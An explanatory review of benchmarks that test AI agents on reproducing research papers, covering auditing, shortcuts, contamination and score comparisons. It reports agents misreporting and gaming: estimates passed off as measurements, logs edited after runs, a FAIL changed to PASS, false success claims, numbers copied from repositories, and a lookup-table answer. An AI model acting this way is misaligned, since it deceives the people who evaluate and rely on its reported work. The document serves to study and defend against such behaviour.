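Each submitted time is about 6.3 times the measured one because the agent timed only part of the data and scaled the result up to a full pass of 2,502 steps. The task asked for a measurement, but the agent presented these estimates as measured times. The estimates themselves are quite reasonable, and a researcher might also scale up a partial result and say so. The records also show that the logs in the agent's folder were edited 8 to 17 minutes after the program finished, so that they gave the larger times. The grading system had kept a separate copy of the program's output, which still had the original times.

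Both sets of times fall inside the accepted ranges, so even a clean rerun would not reveal the switch. The auditor has to compare the submitted file with the program's original output. Before rejecting the result, the Refuter also has to consider whether the task allowed the agent to scale up a partial timing and whether doing so changed the measurement.

An agent can also submit a false record with a sound result. In a task from another paper, the agent had run the experiment and the scores were real, but someone or something had changed a "FAIL" to a "PASS" in the accompanying checks and backdated the files. An auditor who noticed the edits would have good reason to doubt everything else in the folder.

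### Can agents grade themselves?

The easiest way to grade a submission is to have the agent judge its own work. RECLAIM's agents end each run by stating whether they reproduced the result, and 359 runs produced a readable answer. The agents claimed success in 128 of those runs, and the auditor confirmed 73.

| Agent | Claimed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
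| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together | 66 | 36 |
| Total | 128 | 73 |

The totals understate the disagreement because DeepSeek had at least eight confirmed reproductions that it hadn't claimed, and these offset some of the other agents' false claims. At least 33 of MiniMax's claims and at least 30 of Qwen and Muse Spark's combined must be unconfirmed, so at least 63 of the 128 claims, about half, were not confirmed.

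No simple correction would fix this. Discounting every claim by half would be too small a correction for MiniMax and too large for DeepSeek. Some false claims are honest mistakes, like Qwen's report of a better result than the published one for TTPL. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organizers of a large 2026 project to reproduce ICML papers told their judge not to rely on the agents' own verdicts, which seems wise.

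An auditor can still use an agent's report as a guide to the evidence. RECLAIM's agents must name the files that support each number and give one command that would reproduce it, which makes false claims much easier to expose.

### Which submissions should a person check?

Wang and colleagues audit only the results that fall in the accepted range, since the others fail anyway. This saves money and is enough to calculate a pass rate, but it doesn't distinguish a careful attempt that just missed the range from a careless one. RECLAIM can make that distinction because it audits every run.

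With either approach, people still need to check some results, including ones the auditor didn't flag. Reviewing only the flagged results would show how often the flags are right, but not how many violations the auditor missed. Wang and colleagues' reviewers also checked the outcomes that neither auditor had flagged, and they needed these to discover that one auditor was missing nearly two in five violations.

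## Can an agent get the right answer without doing the experiment?

An agent can sometimes get the right answer without doing the experiment because the code is public. The repository may contain the output of an earlier run, so the agent can read the answer from a file. This is a *shortcut*, a way to reach the accepted answer without doing the work the task is meant to test. The model may also have seen the code or the result during training, which researchers call *contamination*. Auditors look for shortcuts in individual runs, but a benchmark builder also needs to know how many tasks have one.

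### CORE-Bench Hard: 20 tasks with stored answers

Nadgir and colleagues found that in 20 of the 45 tasks at CORE-Bench's hard level, an agent could get an answer almost directly from files already there. In practice, those tasks were closer to the easy level.

They found the shortcuts by searching the logs of their best agents with Docent, an online tool in which a language model looks for behavior described in a rubric. The rubric asked three things:

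- If the grader marked a task wrong, had the agent actually solved it?
- If the grader marked it right, had the agent run the paper's code and calculated the answer correctly?
- In either case, could the agent have read the answer from an existing file, or got it by something as simple as counting rows?

People then read the logs of every failed task and every task that the tool had flagged. What they did with a task that an agent had passed depended on how the agent got its answer:

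| What the agent did | What happened to the task |
|---|---|
| Ran the code and calculated the answer | Kept |
| Ran only the part it needed, or wrote a short script instead | Kept |
| Ran the code, but took the answer from an older file | Removed |
| Guessed, or took the answer from an older file without running the code | Removed |

It can be hard to tell a short script from a shortcut. One question is how many methodological arguments researchers had made in defense of some original studies. An agent could answer it by counting the rows marked "TRUE" in one column of a data file, which Nadgir and colleagues list as a flaw. Another is what label the blue line in a plot has. Agents could guess it because the plotting library assigns colors to lines in a fixed order.

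The logs also revealed 15 tasks with errors, four of which had shortcuts too. Of the 15, seven had grading errors, four were impossible, three had unclear questions, and one had an incorrect accepted answer. In all, 31 of the 45 tasks had a problem. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of them and edited the other 15, for example by dropping one question or correcting the grading. They then added ten tasks to make CORE-Bench v1.1.

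A shortcut was available in 20 tasks, but that isn't the number of times agents took one. The best agents still scored close to 100% on the corrected version, which suggests they didn't need the shortcuts. Weaker agents may have depended on them more.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that nobody noticed these problems earlier because older agents usually got stuck installing packages and never got far enough to expose them. That is convincing for the grading errors but less so for the stored answers, since an agent can read a file without installing anything. A benchmark builder could find many stored answers before release by searching each repository for its accepted answer, though this would miss answers in images and those that take a small calculation.

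Log searches also miss problems, because they find only the behavior being searched for and some problems appear only in particular runs. For a companion set of tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, the researchers started with 30 tasks, removed 12, edited eight and added six. After 12 more runs, they had to remove another five.

### RECLAIM: nine copied results

In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues found nine attempts in which the agent's main failure was reporting a number that came with the code. MiniMax-M2.7 made four of them, Muse Spark 1.2 made three, and the other two agents made one each. All nine were among the 268 attempts at papers with released code, or about 3% of them. The true figure could be higher, because each attempt was labeled only with its main failure.

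By the researchers' definition, these agents did run the right experiment. Their result missed the target, and they instead submitted a number from the repository that matched it. This is arguably worse than skipping the experiment, because it hides a useful result. Someone checking the paper would want to know if its code gives a different number on a new machine.

### What does it cost to stop agents from copying?

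**Removing stored outputs** is the most direct remedy, but a file that looks like an output may also be an input. A script that draws a figure may read results that another script saved, and an evaluation may need the authors' trained weights. The file with the "TRUE" column may also be an input, in which case deleting it would break the code. A builder who deletes files therefore has to rerun the whole experiment to check that it still works.

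Nadgir and colleagues mostly changed the tasks instead, which is safer but changes what the benchmark covers. After they removed some tasks and added others, computer science tasks fell from 18 to 13 and medicine tasks rose from 13 to 16.

The paper can also contain the answer, so Kim and colleagues deleted the numerical results from the papers in AutoExperiment. This also has a drawback, because researchers use published numbers to check their work. Salunkhe and colleagues let agents see those numbers, and found that when agents had to rebuild a method, the successful ones often tested part of it against a published value before using much computing time.

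In one RECLAIM task, MiniMax-M2.7 wrote its own version of a baseline method and got 54.2% accuracy, while the paper reported 61.4%. The gap was a clear warning that something was wrong, and without the paper's numbers the agent would have had no way to see it. (It carried on anyway and finished about 25 points below the target.)

**Requiring a record of a new run** leaves both the repository and the paper intact. When the code gives the same output every time, as it does for most CORE-Bench questions, a copied number is identical to a calculated one, so requiring a record is the only way to detect copying. But somebody has to pay for the audit or the rerun, and an agent that did the work but kept poor records may fail. The records also need protection, since RECLAIM's agents could edit their own logs.

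Scoring copied values as zero removes the reward for copying only when the auditor notices it. It also requires a clear rule about what counts as copying. In RECLAIM's Run tier, an agent may download the authors' trained model and measure its accuracy, but it may not report an accuracy that the authors saved in a file. The instructions should explain this difference so that an agent doesn't get a zero for misunderstanding the rule.

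### What could a model remember from training?

AI companies train models on huge collections of public text and code, which probably include many papers and GitHub repositories. The collections may also include copies of a repository, discussions of its bugs, or later papers that quote its results. Companies rarely publish a full list of their training data, so people who build benchmarks usually can't check what a model was trained on.

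How much this helps depends on the task:

| The agent has to | It might remember | Why that may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Run existing code | Which package version works, or how to fix a bug | Its machine may need a different version or fix |
| Write missing functions | The deleted code | It still has to fit the rest of the repository |
| Work from the paper alone | Details that appear only in the authors' code | It still has to build and run everything |
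| Report a number | The published result | An auditor can ask for evidence of a run |

Memory is least useful for installing software on unusual hardware. RECLAIM used computers with Arm processors, and many research packages come ready-made only for the more common x86 processors. Eight of MiniMax-M2.7's attempts in the Run tier failed mainly because of installation problems, and five of those involved packages with no ready-made Arm version. Remembering the authors' installation commands would not have solved this.

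Memory could help much more with replication. A model that has seen the code may correctly fill in a setting that the paper leaves out. This would look like good judgment, but the same model would do worse on a paper it had never seen.

When an agent uses a remembered fix, its score overstates how well it would do on new research. Using the fix isn't cheating, since a human researcher would do the same. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that RECLAIM would count a memorized fix as a success, and that this could raise scores on papers with released code.

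### Has anyone measured contamination?

One test compares a model's performance on tasks from before and after its *training cutoff*, the date its training data end. If the model does worse on the later tasks, it may have relied on memory for the earlier ones.

*Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) compared several models' success rates on ordinary software tasks from before and after their training cutoffs, using the AutoCodeRover scaffold. On SWA-Bench, every model had a lower success rate after its cutoff, but only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. SWEE-Bench, which uses less popular projects, showed no sign of a drop. This pattern is consistent with contamination, because popular code is more likely to appear many times in the training data. It is only weak evidence about research code, which usually has far fewer users.

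SciCoQA offers a more relevant clue. Most of the eight best models did worst at finding discrepancies between papers and their code when the papers were from 2025, which were largely too new to be in the models' training data. Baumgärtner and Gurevych take this as a sign that models benefit from having seen a paper and its code. But the newer papers may have been harder for other reasons, such as longer or more complicated repositories. The models also only had to read the code, not run it.

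Baumgärtner and Gurevych also gave models the code without the paper. On the real discrepancies, the models' detection rate fell by an average of 19.2 percentage points, or about half. The models may have been able to detect discrepancies without the paper because some repositories summarize it in their README or because some models had memorized it, but this test can't separate the two explanations.

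AutoExperiment's results without the paper are similarly ambiguous. Kim and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's success on tasks with one function missing to clues in the surrounding code, but GPT-4o could also have memorized the missing code. Two other results suggest that memorization didn't play a large part. GPT-4o failed every task with four functions missing, which a model that had memorized the code wouldn't have done. The agents' first attempts also crashed 69.4% of the time, more often than one would expect of code copied from memory.

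A better test would give the same agent both the original experiment and an equally difficult version with a slight change to something the model might have memorized. If the agent succeeds much more often on the original, memory is a likely reason. The test would need many such pairs because agents' results vary from run to run.

SciCoQA's 543 artificial discrepancies show that altering code on a large scale is practical. Models rank in nearly the same order on these as on the real discrepancies, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of scores. However, GPT-5 made the alterations and then did unusually well at finding them, so benchmark builders should avoid testing a model on changes that model made.

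### Do the usual defenses work?

**Blocking the network** stops an agent from downloading the answer during the test. FrontierCS 2 does this. PaperBench allows internet access but forbids using the authors' code. RECLAIM provides no general web search, but agents can still open addresses they know or can work out. Nadgir and colleagues gave agents full web access in their CORE-Bench tests, so agents could look up published results even after the researchers had dealt with the stored files.

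Blocking all internet access also prevents the agent from installing packages, unless the benchmark's builder supplies local copies. Blocking only the paper's repository is easier, but other people's copies remain available. Neither block affects what the model learned in training.

**Using new papers** deals with memory more directly. Seo and colleagues chose papers from 2024 conferences because their main models' training data ended in October 2023. They conclude that contamination probably didn't affect their results much, though they can't rule out indirect exposure. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that others can rebuild it every year from the latest conferences.

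A paper's conference date doesn't reliably show when it became public. RECLAIM's 100 papers all come from NeurIPS 2025, but at least five were online before 2025, including one that had been online since March 2023. Benchmark builders should check when the preprint and the code first appeared.

New papers are also soon older than the agents being tested. All four agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested came out after the papers, so even the first scores could be contaminated. Replacing the papers every year helps, but a change in the average score could then be due to the papers as well as the agents.

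A new repository can contain old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models for signs of memorization on 580 repositories created in late 2023, after the models' reported cutoffs. It flagged 68 to 82 repositories per model (12% to 14%). The test's threshold should flag about 29 (5%) by chance, which is less than half of the number flagged for any model. The paper's explanation is that new projects reuse older code, structure and documentation. Research projects often start from an existing codebase.

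Keeping the test private prevents later models from training on its questions and answers. RECLAIM instead published its targets, the configurations that agents are supposed to work out, and the full record of every graded run. A future model trained on those records could learn how another agent reproduced each paper.

But secrecy can only cover the benchmark's own material, because the papers and repositories are already public. Testing a model that runs on a company's servers also means sending the tasks to that company. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding and correcting errors. Nicholas Carlini, who didn't help build CORE-Bench, found grading errors in its hard level and shared them with Nadgir and colleagues. A reasonable compromise is to publish some of the tasks and keep a similar set private. A large gap between an agent's scores on the two sets would be a warning sign of contamination.

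**Choosing papers without released code** leaves no stored outputs to copy and probably no official code for the model to have memorized. None of RECLAIM's nine copied results came from such papers. But the model may still have been trained on the paper and its results, and somebody may publish an implementation later. Choosing these papers also changes the task from reproduction to replication, so this method can't be used for a benchmark meant to test whether agents can run existing code.

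**Changing the experiment** is probably the best option for such a benchmark. If the agent has to use a different dataset or random seed, neither the repository nor the model's memory is likely to contain the answer. SUPER's shrunken experiments have the same advantage. The agent may still remember how to get the code running, but it has to run the code to get the number. The drawbacks, as with SUPER, are that somebody has to compute the new result first and that a match no longer confirms any published result.

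## What do the scores show, and how far can they be compared?

In 2026 the best agent on the corrected version of CORE-Bench solved every task, while the best agent in RECLAIM's hardest tier reproduced 15% of the papers. These results are compatible, partly because better models were only one reason CORE-Bench scores rose so fast.

### How CORE-Bench Hard went from 21% to 95%

The top score at CORE-Bench's hard level was 21% in September 2024 and 95% in December 2025. It rose in three steps:

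| Agent | Score | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in CORE-Agent | 21% | |
| Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent | 42% | The model |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 78% | The scaffold |
| The same run, graded again | 95% | The grading |

The last two steps took about a week. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports that the team had just published the 42% score when Nicholas Carlini sent them a scaffold that used Claude Code. With that scaffold, the same model scored 78%.

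The team had assumed that it could compare models fairly by running them all in one scaffold. Its scores for four Claude models suggest otherwise:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 scores higher than its successor, Opus 4.5, in CORE-Agent but 36 points lower in Claude Code. The team isn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped older models and hindered newer ones. These are single runs, so small gaps mean little, but 36 points is 16 of the 45 tasks. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard's page for the benchmark, the whole test cost $87 with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, compared with at least $153 for the runs that scored 42%.

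The third step came from checking the grader. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had passed 35 of the 45 tasks, and the team found eight tasks that were graded unfairly. In some, the builders' runs had all given exactly the same result, so the grader allowed no rounding differences. In others, the question had several reasonable readings and the grader accepted only one. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to all eight as correct. It dropped a ninth task because the code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

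That left two failures in 44 tasks. In these the agent couldn't resolve package conflicts or find the right result. (Eight extra passes would make 43 of 44, but the published 95.5% is 42 of 44, so the agent may already have passed one of the eight.)

The leaderboard shows a corrected score only for this top run. It still lists Sonnet 4.5 at 62% under the old grading, so the real gap between that model and the 95% score is unknown.

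### CORE-Bench v1.1

Nadgir and colleagues later found errors in 15 tasks, in addition to the shortcuts. Some were simple slips, such as a question that asks for the highest value on a plot's vertical axis when the accepted answer was the lowest. Others were hard to foresee. For one task, the builders' three runs had all given the same answer, but several agents failed it for no visible reason. The researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varies between runs.

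On the corrected version, Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks and several other agents solved 38. Each task is worth 2.6 percentage points, and a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true success rate of 91%. Nobody can therefore use these scores to rank the agents by accuracy, a problem researchers call *saturation*.

The perfect score came from CORE-Agent, the scaffold in which Opus 4.5 had scored only 42% a few months earlier. Time limits may be part of the reason. Nadgir and colleagues gave CORE-Agent five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes. Five of the seven failures by their two agents in Claude Code were timeouts. But extra time isn't enough by itself, since GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent solved only about half the tasks.

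Even the scaffold's version can affect the score. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0, where it ran fewer commands and wrote about a quarter as much text. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the scaffold's version and time limit.

Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures across three models and four scaffolds. In 18, the agent reported the wrong metric or made a mistake in the calculation. In 14, it ran out of time after a string of failed repairs. Agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that gave up on the authors' code and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where some attempts used repairs and others used rewrites, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because agents are more likely to rewrite badly broken code.

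Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether high scores carry over to other fields. Their second set has 19 tasks: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve versions of Codex CLI, with different models and settings, solved between 84% and 100% of them. This suggests that the agents can handle code from unfamiliar fields, though the scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers found five of the faulty tasks they removed by examining these agents' failures and didn't examine the successes as closely.

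### Do agents save people time?

Once agents can solve nearly every task, it is more useful to ask whether they help the people who do this work. In Nadgir and colleagues' trial, working with an agent roughly halved the time a reproduction took. The researchers randomly assigned papers to people, who each reproduced five with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and five without AI. The true gain may be larger, because the time limit cut off only manual attempts.

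In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the person only had to start it. In the other six, people stepped in to answer questions, suggest a different approach or, in one case, correct major errors. The participants found the agent most useful for setting up the software, which they mentioned after every session.

The trial measured speed, not accuracy. The only answers available for comparison were the published ones. The Institute for Replication had already assessed the ten social science papers, two of which hadn't reproduced perfectly, but the researchers didn't know beforehand whether the ten machine learning papers would reproduce. The participants were all co-authors of the study and knew when they were using an agent. Working through the code by hand also teaches a person how it works, a benefit the trial didn't measure.

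### What happened on RECLAIM?

RECLAIM's papers come with whatever their authors released, and agents did much worse on them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of four agents, reproduced 14 of the 34 papers in the Run tier (41%) and 9 of the 33 in Retrain (27%). In Reimplement, Muse Spark 1.2 did best with 5 of 33 (15%), one more than DeepSeek.

The samples are small, and Salunkhe and colleagues ran each agent only once per paper. With 14 successes in 34 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 58%. Chance is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's drop from Run to Reimplement, but it could explain the drop from Run to Retrain. For each of the other three agents, the success rates in Run and Retrain differed by no more than nine percentage points. So there is reasonable evidence that agents do worse without the authors' code, but little evidence that missing weights make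 a difference.

A language model read the records of the 400 attempts and gave each a main outcome:

| Main outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
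| Couldn't install or build the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Reported a number that came with the code | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The labels are approximate. For example, the auditor confirmed 73 reproductions, but the table lists one of them as a measurement of the wrong model or file.

The agents' most common clear mistake was writing a method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Stronger agents did this less often, but they were no better at avoiding the wrong model or file, which is easy to pick when the release contradicts the paper. For seven papers, the description or settings file of a released model gives a different setting from the paper's.

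The agent ran the authors' own main script in 58 of the 73 successes and 160 of the 299 labeled failures. This gap resembles the CORE-Bench finding about repairs and rewrites, but part of it arises because papers in the Reimplement tier, where agents failed most often, have no such script.

Salunkhe and colleagues also found that agents rarely ran out of computing time. Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. On the 12 papers with the largest computing budgets, the four agents used 6.2% of their available GPU time and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. The benchmark's builders had estimated most of the budgets themselves, and some were probably too generous, but only a large overestimate would explain 6.2%. More likely, the agents stopped or settled for something smaller before they had done the long training runs.

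Incomplete code may also partly explain the low scores. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues examined 100 random papers from the same conference. They found released code for 87, but only 8 had code that their auditing agent could locate for every result it traced. RECLAIM needs only one result per paper, so incomplete code should affect its scores much less than that 8% suggests. Missing code still makes a perfect score unlikely, even for a very capable agent.

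### Why are ReproBridge-Bench's scores so much higher?

With the authors' original code, the models in ReproBridge-Bench reproduced between 67.6% and 89.2% of the results. RECLAIM's agents reproduced between 10% and 27% of its papers. Almost everything about the two tests is different:

| | RECLAIM | ReproBridge-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse Spark 1.2, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 | Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
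| Papers with code | 67 of 100 | All 36 |
| One task | A paper's central claim | One number from a main table |
| Check before testing | People confirmed which files were available | Five people tried to reproduce the number |
| Experiment's settings | The agent works them out | The task names the dataset, metric and statistic |
| Runs | One | Three |

Salunkhe and colleagues left Claude, GPT and Gemini out of RECLAIM because of cost, so no model was tested on both benchmarks. The choice of model clearly matters, since Opus 5 scored 21.6 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same ReproBridge-Bench tasks. Testing one of these models on RECLAIM would best show how much of the gap between the two benchmarks' scores is due to models. RECLAIM's four agents used 1,888 H100-hours in total, or about $940 per agent at the builders' prices, and model fees would be extra.

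Wang and colleagues dropped the 29.7% of results that people couldn't reproduce or that needed too much computing. If they had kept those results and every agent had failed on them, Opus 5's score would have fallen from 89.2% to about 63%, and Gemini's from 67.6% to about 48%. DeepSeek's rate on RECLAIM's papers with code was 34%. Screening explains a good part of the gap between these scores and RECLAIM's, but probably not all of it.

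**Size of a task.** The 1,029 tasks in ReproBridge-Bench come from 387 experiments, so one working script often completes several tasks. For 398 of the tasks, the agent only has to evaluate a model or method, not repeat the full procedure. In RECLAIM, an agent that picks the wrong experiment gets no credit for the paper.

Agents in both tests could see the published number, but only agents in RECLAIM had to find the configuration that produced it. 46 attempts failed mainly because the agent ran the wrong experiment.

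Salunkhe and colleagues ran every model in the same plain scaffold, which they consider the fairest choice. CORE-Bench's history gives reason to doubt this, because a shared scaffold can suit one model and hold back another. Wang and colleagues used different scaffolds for different companies' models and warn against reading too much into comparisons between those models.

The number of runs is the one difference that can't explain the gap. Repeating the test makes ReproBridge-Bench's average scores more reliable, but it doesn't make them higher.

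### ICML 2026 papers, counted three ways

Scores can differ just as much when the papers come from one conference. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and the website AlphaXiv invited people to reproduce ICML 2026 papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part over 19 days and published 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers. A logbook is a record of an agent's commands and results.

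An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced results in 266, or 12%. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was reported false or remained in dispute. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11%. Only papers attempted by at least two teams can have conflicting results, so the rate among those papers must be higher if any paper had only one team. A single agent's verdict on a paper is therefore weak evidence.

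Some of the problems were real, such as padding (filler added to make texts the same length) that had distorted one paper's evaluation. But reviewers overturned some of the claims that a paper was wrong. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organizers rechecked every such claim.

Hugging Face let participants pick their own papers and use whichever agent they liked, so the 12% is not a success rate for any particular agent. It is also weak evidence of how many ICML papers are correct, because many claims stayed unresolved when files were missing or the tests were too small. The rules in *Reproducing ICML 2026* required an attempt even when a paper had no code, and allowed small-scale tests when the real experiment wasn't feasible, as long as the logbook labeled them as "toy".

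A second project covered all 168 papers that ICML chose for talks. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes this project by SAI, a group co-founded by a University of Chicago professor. SAI's review system runs a paper's code and compares the output with each of the paper's claims. It completed this check for 105 papers. In 34 of them, more than 40% of the claims held up, and in only 8 did more than 80% hold up.

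The article's headline misleadingly turned this into the statement that only 8% of top papers can be fully reproduced. A claim can fail this test because a file is missing or because a public model the paper used has gone offline. Cost is another obstacle, as Huxiu puts the median for fully reproducing one paper at about $8,900, while RECLAIM's most expensive tasks have a GPU budget of $192.

| Papers from ICML 2026 | What was counted | Result |
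|---|---|---|
| ReproBridge-Bench: Spotlights with code | Numbers from the main tables | People reproduced 70.3% |
| SAI: papers chosen for talks | Claims in each paper | The median paper scored about 29% |
| Open reproductions: papers that participants chose | Whole papers | 12% fully reproduced |

The figure in the last row would be low even if most claims were easy to reproduce. The logbooks cover 35,908 claims, or about 16 per paper. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of reproducing each claim, it would reproduce all 16 only 19% of the time.

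The way a paper is divided into claims can also raise a score. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent matched all 158 of its targets in 12 runs on four papers, but it chose the targets itself, and they changed from run to run. The result is useful evidence that an agent can match targets it sets for itself. It can't be compared with results from RECLAIM, where the builders fixed one target per paper in advance.

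### ReproBAIT: rebuilding biological AI tools

Some developers of biological AI tools publish a paper but keep their code private, for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested whether agents could rebuild such tools from the training data and either a paper's abstract or its full text. The agents had 12 hours on one modest GPU and no internet access.

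The test covers selected functions of three tools. Two are the protein design tools ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3, and the third is an unnamed molecule design tool whose code is private. Agents could build each tool however they liked. A separate program then compared their version with the original on one main metric.

Given the full paper, Claude Opus 5 matched the private tool and averaged 109.5% of ProteinMPNN's score. The agent was working to raise that particular score, so its version may not be better overall. No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol matched RFdiffusion3's score, but by returning known protein structures from a lookup table.

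Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate signs that the agents had memorized some of the public code. They also emphasize each agent's best of three attempts, because someone copying a tool would keep the best version. That makes sense for judging the risk, but those figures shouldn't be compared with averages from other benchmarks.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also much newer than anything on the CORE-Bench leaderboard, where the latest models date from November 2025. FrontierCS 2 has scores for even newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but in its tasks, agents have to beat the authors' code.

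### Does a high score mean that an agent can do new research?

Falck and colleagues argue that replication and new research need similar skills. Papers leave out details, so anyone replicating one has to form a hypothesis about what the authors did, test it and try again. Falck's team therefore used replication tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small "AI Scientist" model that directs coding agents.

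The argument is stronger for replication than for reproduction. An agent that repairs a package conflict in CORE-Bench is doing something researchers need to do, but it doesn't have to choose an experiment. The human experts who ranked Faraday's work above that of leading models were judging replications, so their rankings support the view that practice at replication makes an agent better at it. The rankings don't show whether that practice also helps with original research.

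An agent reproducing a paper can check its work against the published result, as RECLAIM's successful agents often did when they rebuilt a method. A researcher with a new method has no published number to compare the final result with, but can still catch some mistakes by testing older methods.

Systems that attempt the whole research process are harder to grade for the same reason. Salunkhe and colleagues describe MLReplicate, a 2026 benchmark of 45 papers written by six automated research systems. Its automated review accepted 10 of the papers, but 59% of the human reviews of those 10 reported fabricated or unsupported claims. Salunkhe and colleagues also cite an earlier study of AI-written papers, in which the share judged comparable to human work ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which model judged them.

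Nadgir and colleagues' results point to a related weakness. They ran five agents on CORE-Bench v1.1 five more times and asked how confident each agent was in its answers. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%. None did better than random guessing at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. This does little harm on a benchmark, where the grader already has the answers, but in new research somebody would have to check all of the agent's results to find the wrong ones.
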